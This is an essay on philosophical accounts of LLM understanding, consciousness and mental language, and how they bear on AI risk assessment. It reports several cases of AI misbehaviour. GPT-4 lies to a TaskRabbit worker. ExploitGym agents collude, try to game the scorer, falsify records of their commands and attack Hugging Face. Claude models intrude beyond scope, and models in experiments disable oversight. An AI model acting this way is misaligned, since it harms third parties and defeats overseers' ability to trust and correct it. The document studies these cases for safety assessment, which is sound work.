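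Millière and Buckner define a world model minimally as a representation that preserves the structure of a domain and that the system's success depends on. Othello-GPT appears to have one. It does not seem to have a single coherent model, which a stricter definition would require, and there is no evidence that it plans by simulating future moves, although a transformer trained on chess does look several moves ahead. A network that relies on local heuristics can be right almost every time and still go wrong in a rare position where too many of them fail together.

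It is uncertain how far this carries over to LLMs, since Othello is a small closed world with exact rules. The 2024 paper describes an experiment on language models fine-tuned on stories about beakers of coloured liquid. Researchers combined the models' internal states from a story in which someone emptied one beaker with those from a story in which someone emptied another. The models then more often continued as if both beakers were empty, though not always. This is some evidence that the models' internal states contain an approximate record of a situation described in words, though the setting was very simple.

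### Meaning, intention and reasoning

Millière and Buckner argue that whether LLMs' words have meaning depends on the theory of meaning. If a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, LLMs have learned a good deal of it. If reference passes down a chain of earlier uses, their words may refer to things, though some versions of that theory require an intention to use a name as others do. Millière has also argued, with Dimitri Coelho Mollo, that fine-tuning on human ratings can connect a model's internal states with the world even if the model has never received an image. Raters prefer factually accurate answers, so training selects states that contribute to accuracy. On this view, a model doesn't need a camera or a robot body to have that connection, and having one wouldn't guarantee it.

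In 2024, Millière and Buckner were more negative about communicative intentions. Someone who writes "She left the company in a strong position" may mean that the company was strong or that she was. Millière and Buckner doubted that there is any fact about which of these an LLM means, because LLMs plausibly lack stable intentions. Chatbots readily took back what they had said when a user told them they were wrong. Still, the two philosophers allowed that LLMs might have something like communicative intentions in a limited sense. During a safety test of GPT-4, a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its private reasoning that it should hide this and invent an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Millière and Buckner call the case an anecdote, and the testers had given the model its goal, but the model came up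 with the lie itself.

The 2026 survey is less definite, describing it as unclear whether LLMs can form the intentions that some theories of reference require. It cites Nuhu Osman Attah's argument that the design of LLMs can support communicative intentions if the definition of such intentions is not too demanding.

Reasoning can also be defined strictly or loosely. A strict account requires a reasoner to take the premises to justify the conclusion, so a system without beliefs cannot reason. A looser account defines reasoning by the kind of procedure that leads from one internal state to the next. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on those particular words, while a general rule, such as inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P, works whatever P and Q are about. Transformers trained on simple computer programs have learned a general procedure for tracing which value a variable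 holds. In LLMs trained on ordinary text, researchers found a general circuit for syllogisms, but the model's knowledge of the world could override it when a valid conclusion was false. People make similar mistakes, so this alone does not show that LLMs fail to reason.

Millière and Buckner (2026) conclude that there is increasingly suggestive evidence that LLMs can, at least in principle, reason in the looser sense. They warn against treating a model's written steps as a record of its reasoning, because some models reach correct answers after invalid or nonsensical steps.

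The 2026 survey does not discuss risk assessment. The 2024 paper comes closest, warning that safety researchers cannot assume findings from small, openly available models will hold for the largest ones that companies deploy. Neither work gives a view on whether understanding makes a system more dangerous.

### Why Chalmers treats consciousness separately

Chalmers defines intelligence in terms of what a system can do, so tests can measure it, but there is no agreed test for subjective experience. A system's score on an intelligence test therefore cannot show whether it is conscious.

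Chalmers considers several possible signs of consciousness in LLMs and finds most of them weak. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that its language model LaMDA was sentient, relying heavily on the model's own statements. He had asked LaMDA whether it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and the answer was yes. When someone put the same question to GPT-3 with "sentient" changed to "not sentient", some of its answers were also yes. Chalmers gives more weight to the wide range of tasks LLMs can do, since many researchers regard the flexible use of information across domains as a sign of consciousness. He thinks this gives a limited reason to take seriously the possibility that LLMs are conscious.

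He also doubts that understanding or consciousness requires senses. A thinker without a body could in principle reason about mathematics or its own existence, and have conscious thoughts without experiencing colour or touch. Text also carries traces of its writers' sensory experience, and models trained on text alone sometimes develop representations of colour and space with the same structure as those from sensory training. This reply removes one reason for saying that LLMs could never understand anything, though it does not show that existing ones do.

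### Six requirements and two calculations

Chalmers then lists six things that consciousness might require and that LLMs of the time arguably lacked:

- Biology, on the view that only living tissue, or its particular electrochemistry, can produce experience. Chalmers rejects this view.
- Senses and a body.
- Models of the world and of the system itself. He thought LLMs' models of their own processing especially poor.
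- Recurrent processing, which means feedback loops that let internal states persist. Information in a transformer passes almost entirely in one direction, although each new token becomes part of the next input.
- A global workspace, a central store of limited capacity that collects information from specialised parts of a system and makes it available to the others.
- Unified agency, meaning stable goals and beliefs of the system's own. LLMs can take on many characters, the feature that Shanahan describes as role play.

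He finds the last three objections the strongest. He also thinks that all the objections except the one about biology are temporary, because developers could build systems with the missing features.

To illustrate how the objections add up, he supposes that each requirement has a one-in-three chance of being genuine. For self-models, recurrent processing and a global workspace, he thinks a figure at least this high fits how much support the theories behind them have among researchers. If the six chances were independent, the probability that none of the requirements is genuine would be

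(2/3)⁶ = 64/729 ≈ 9%

A system that lacked all six proposed requirements could be conscious only if none of them is actually necessary. The requirements are not really independent, which raises the chance that such a system is conscious. If either all six were necessary or none were, the chance would be two in three. Requirements that nobody has thought of would lower it. Chalmers settles on a confidence of somewhere under 10% that the LLMs of the time were conscious.

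The 9% figure applies only to a system that lacks all six requirements. Senses and a body count as one requirement, so a system that gained them would still lack five, and the same arithmetic would give (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. Before applying the 9% to later systems that process images, keep a memory or pursue long tasks, one has to work out which of the six requirements they meet.

Chalmers thinks it reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that sophisticated systems with senses, a body and the other non-biological features will exist within a decade, and at least a 50% chance that such systems would be conscious. He multiplies these to get at least a 25% chance of conscious systems within a decade. In an afterword from July 2023, he says that progress had been faster than expected and that his predictions might be somewhat conservative.

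Chalmers warns readers against taking these numbers too seriously, which he calls "specious precision". The one-in-three chances are round numbers chosen for illustration, and his own views lean somewhat more towards consciousness being widespread. The calculation is still useful because a reader who disagrees can identify which requirement they would weight differently and see how much that changes the answer.

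### Harms to people and to AI systems

Chalmers thinks the moral question arises even for AI systems without human-level intelligence. If fish are conscious, it matters how people treat them, and the same would be true of an AI system with the experience of a mouse. He mentions new harms to both humans and AI systems, but does not describe how either would come about.

He therefore offers his list as both a research programme and a set of red flags. Each feature developers add might bring a system closer to consciousness, whether or not they intend it, and he thinks creating conscious AI without noticing could be a disaster. He urges particular caution about systems built to model a single unified agent.

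## Whether understanding matters for judging risk

Long before chatbots like ChatGPT, Chalmers considered the objection that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding anything or being conscious. He discussed it in *The Singularity* (2010), a paper on what might happen if machines became more intelligent than people, and set it aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. He argued that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent or conscious.

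AI developers' risk assessments take a similar approach. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to argue that its models pose little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims or habits that conflict with what their developers intended. The claims mostly concern the models' covert capabilities, the harm that misalignment could cause and the measures that would limit it. None of them is about understanding or consciousness.

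But an assessor still has to predict what a system will do, and people usually predict behaviour from beliefs and aims. So people can still disagree about whether it matters that a harmful aim is only role-played, whether watching behaviour is enough, and whether mental terms help or mislead.

### When the harmful aim is only played

Shanahan and colleagues hold that an agent playing a dangerous character can do the same damage as one that means it. An incident in July 2026, during OpenAI's tests of AI agents on the ExploitGym benchmark, bears on their claim. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness, which is impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the benchmark's targets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models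 and datasets.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get it to accept a cheat. The investigators had an AI system classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled this as the main motive for about 60, and a search for solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

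Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, with the reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The philosophers' accounts suggest different descriptions of this motive, though applying them to the incident is an inference. On a literal reading, the agents wanted to know about the scorer. Shanahan might say that they played members of a team of hackers, a role with many examples in fiction and on internet forums. On Chalmers's definition, they had at least a quasi-desire to know about the scorer. The harm the intrusion has already done to Hugging Face is the same whichever description is right.

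The motive matters more for predicting the next incident. If the agents were attacking to get information about the scorer, then giving them solvable tasks, or telling them exactly how the scoring works, should remove most of the reason to attack. If they were mainly acting out of loyalty to their team, a message board full of busy agents might draw them into an attack even when there was nothing to learn about a scorer. There is some evidence for the second explanation too. In the classification, 25 of the 100 agents were acting partly on an assignment from another agent, and 21 partly to help their peers. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others.

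Developers could test the two explanations by repeating the exercise with solvable tasks, and again without the message board. Neither experiment would require them to decide whether the agents literally wanted anything. Wijk and colleagues could not run such experiments on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. Their investigation also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

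Pretence can also matter when a system has been told that its surroundings are not real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A person in that position would have made an honest mistake, and we would expect them to stop once they discovered that the target was real. An assessor can check whether a model does the same by giving it increasingly clear evidence that a target is real and noting when it stops.

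That configuration error does not explain a similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. To judge how likely this is to happen again, an assessor would want to know whether and how the model internally represented the difference between the simulated network and the outside world, which does not depend on whether the model is conscious.

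### Checking behaviour or looking inside

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan contrasted an LLM with a theorem prover, a program whose conclusions people can trust because it derives them by fixed rules of logic. An LLM can produce text that looks like a valid argument, but nothing in its design guarantees that the argument is valid.

By 2026, a separate program could provide that guarantee. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that in November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. Mathematicians can therefore trust the proofs without knowing how the models found them or whether the models understood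 them, though someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean says what mathematicians mean by the theorem. Shanahan was right that trust in a proof rests on faithfulness to logic, but a separate checker can provide that faithfulness when an LLM writes the proof.

An agent that acts in the world is much harder to check than a proof. A finished proof stays correct whatever the model does next, but an agent with access to a company's email and bank account will keep meeting new situations. Software can block any payment above a set limit because that rule is easy to state exactly. Nobody has a definition of "misleading a customer" that is exact enough for a program to apply to every email.

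Assessors therefore rely on samples of behaviour. Suppose an agent commits no fraud in 1,000 independent tests. If its true rate of fraud per task is p, the chance of seeing no fraud at all is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The tests are therefore quite compatible with a fraud rate of two in a thousand, which would be a lot of fraud for an agent that handles a million tasks. Even this limit holds only if the tests resemble the tasks the agent will meet in use. They may not, and some models can tell when they are in a test. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk report that such awareness may be more common than it believes, and that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

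The record of behaviour can also be wrong. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents developed a way to make it look as though they had run a different command from the one they actually ran. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. These were small tests that were easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out better-hidden cases.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, says that safety requires more than a record of behaviour, and calls it "crucial" to know an AI system's goals and its models of the world. He proposes to work these out from the system's internal mechanisms and express them as propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. This requires knowing the whole proposition as well as which concepts are active, because the concepts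 *kill* and *humans* appear both in "kill humans" and in "don't kill humans". It also requires knowing the system's attitude to the proposition. A system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may have the goal of causing one, and only the second would be alarming.

Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most relevant attitudes, such as its goals and judgements. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of winning, then the goal of making that move. He doesn't require the system to have a mind. In his broad sense, even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another. So his view about safety doesn't depend on whether AI systems literally believe or want anything.

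Existing methods are a long way from a thought log:

- Researchers can edit a "fact" inside a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises people who want to see the tower to fly there. But if they give the edited model the words "Rome has a tower called", it does not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit seems to have changed its responses to certain wordings rather than a general belief about the tower.
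- Probes like those used on Othello-GPT can recover facts about board games and miniature worlds. To train them, researchers need to know which statements are true, which is much harder outside such worlds. It is also unclear how to extend them from beliefs to goals.
- Sparse autoencoders, a second kind of network trained to break a model's activity down into separate features, have found features for millions of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They do not yet show reliably how the model combines these into propositions, or whether it treats a proposition as a belief or a goal.
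- A model's written reasoning is already in sentences and sometimes mentions goals, but it often misstates why the model gave its answer and leaves things out.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had designed to tell, from a model's activity, whether it took a statement to be true. Some did worse than chance on negated statements, which suggests that they were responding to something that stays the same when "not" is added. For example, a probe that responded to the familiar link between Paris and France would label both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true. An assessor who used such a probe as a lie detector could be misled more often than one who ignored it.

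Millière also addresses safety directly in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), where he argues that fine-tuning gives models shallow habits of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, without a real capacity to weigh these norms when they conflict. Attackers exploit this by making it seem unhelpful to refuse a harmful request. People can be manipulated in similar ways, but they are better able to notice the conflict and think it through. On this view, the capacity to weigh conflicting norms, which people might count as part of "understanding", would make a system safer, and testers who use only familiar conflicts could miss its absence. Millière drew his conclusion from models of 2025 and earlier, so testers would have to try unfamiliar conflicts on newer ones to see whether it still holds.

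An assessor can sometimes avoid the question of what is inside a system by showing that the system isn't capable enough to cause the harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

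This argument requires no view about understanding, but it gets weaker as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Once nobody can rule out that a model could cause a catastrophe, the case for its safety has to rest on what it tends to do and on safeguards. Methods for reading a model's goals should therefore become more valuable, although neither METR review makes that argument about philosophy.

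Researchers could test how much internal methods add by training a model to pursue a hidden aim and asking two teams to discover it. One team would see only the model's behaviour, while the other could also examine its internal activity. If the second team did no better across many such models, there would be little reason to require internal methods before calling a system safe.

### Whether mental terms mislead assessors

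AI safety researchers use "scheming" to mean that a system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. The term implies that the system has goals, knows that people would object to them, and hides them for that reason. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that the research up to then could not support strong claims that AI systems scheme or that they don't. A year later, the institute reported the incident with Claude Mythos 5.

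They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and observers took this as a new phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were prompting many of Nim's signs without realising it. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs long and mostly repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat", as one would expect if he had only learned that more signing brought food sooner. The earlier researchers had relied on impressive anecdotes and had not asked what the apes would do if they had no grasp of grammar.

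Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. Models sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism to achieve the original goal. This shows that they could do so under a forceful instruction, but is weaker evidence of how often they would do it without one. The researchers wrote that the transcripts made clear that models "understand that they are scheming". Summerfield and colleagues reply that it is contested whether written reasoning reveals what a model is really doing. In another study, hints often changed a model's answers, but its written reasoning mentioned using them in only 20 to 30% of cases.

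They therefore ask researchers to use control conditions and to avoid unwarranted mental language. They do not deny that AI systems may scheme or even threaten humanity's existence, and say they want better methods because such risks deserve to be taken seriously. Their criticism also applies to the Hugging Face case, in which METR inferred motives largely from the agents' written reasoning.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the opposite view of mental language in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, which they take to be literally true. They argue that answering a question normally involves knowing something, knowing involves believing, and acting involves intending. They conclude that advanced LLMs literally have knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions. Their claim is about what LLMs are, and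 the idea that assessors would do better to speak this way is an inference from it. Even if an agent has intentions, an assessor still has to find out what they are.

Anthropic researchers give a more practical reason for using mental terms. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that an LLM learns to simulate many characters in its first round of training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This is close to Shanahan's account of role play, but their advice differs. If users are dealing with something like a character in a story, one can predict a good deal by asking what such a character would think and do. They therefore recommend anthropomorphic reasoning about AI psychology, and suggest adding stories about admirable AI characters to the training text.

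An example in Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, an introduction for general readers, shows both how to use this advice and how to misuse it. Claude once promised staff at the company that it would bring them snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. A character drawn from human writing would naturally say this, but the promise did not show that the system could deliver snacks. Shanahan warns mainly against inferring what a system can do from what its character says, so the two views conflict less than their wording suggests.

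In the Hugging Face incident, reasoning by analogy with people would have predicted some of the agents' behaviour. Like many people in a crowd, they used the fact that others were taking part as an excuse to join in. Describing the agents in mental terms also explains why the attack happened at all. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce passing answers. They held back because, after reading the paper on the benchmark, they believed the scorer would check how they had got those answers. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never built such a check. It is difficult to explain why the agents worked for days to defeat a check that did not exist without saying that they believed it did, or using another word for the same thing.

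The analogy would have failed in other respects. If hundreds of people had known about a crime like this, at least a few would probably have reported it. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. An assessor would therefore have been wrong to count on the agents to report one another.

Leaving out mental terms can mislead too. The investigators used AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and one summarised a case in which an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description. Wijk and colleagues considered the summary substantially misleading because it did not clearly state that this was deceptive. Readers would have understood the purpose of the description if the summary had called it deceptive.

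Mental terms are most useful when they lead to testable predictions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its models' intrusions partly to "motivated reasoning". People engage in motivated reasoning when they accept weak arguments for a conclusion because they want it to be true. If the term fits a model, the model should accept weaker evidence that an action is allowed when it needs the action to finish its task than when it doesn't. Researchers could test this by varying whether the model needs the action while keeping the evidence the same. If the model's standards did not change, "motivated reasoning" would be the wrong diagnosis, and training designed to correct it might not prevent another intrusion.

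Chalmers suggests "goals", "models" and "probabilities" as less loaded alternatives to "desires", "beliefs" and "credences". Experimenters could also test whether such substitutions improve judgement. They could give assessors the same account of an agent's past behaviour, worded in mental terms for half of them and in plainer terms for the rest, and ask both groups to predict what the agent did in situations the account did not cover. If the group given mental terms made worse predictions, that would support the warnings from Shanahan and from Summerfield and colleagues. Better predictions would support the advice of Marks and colleagues.
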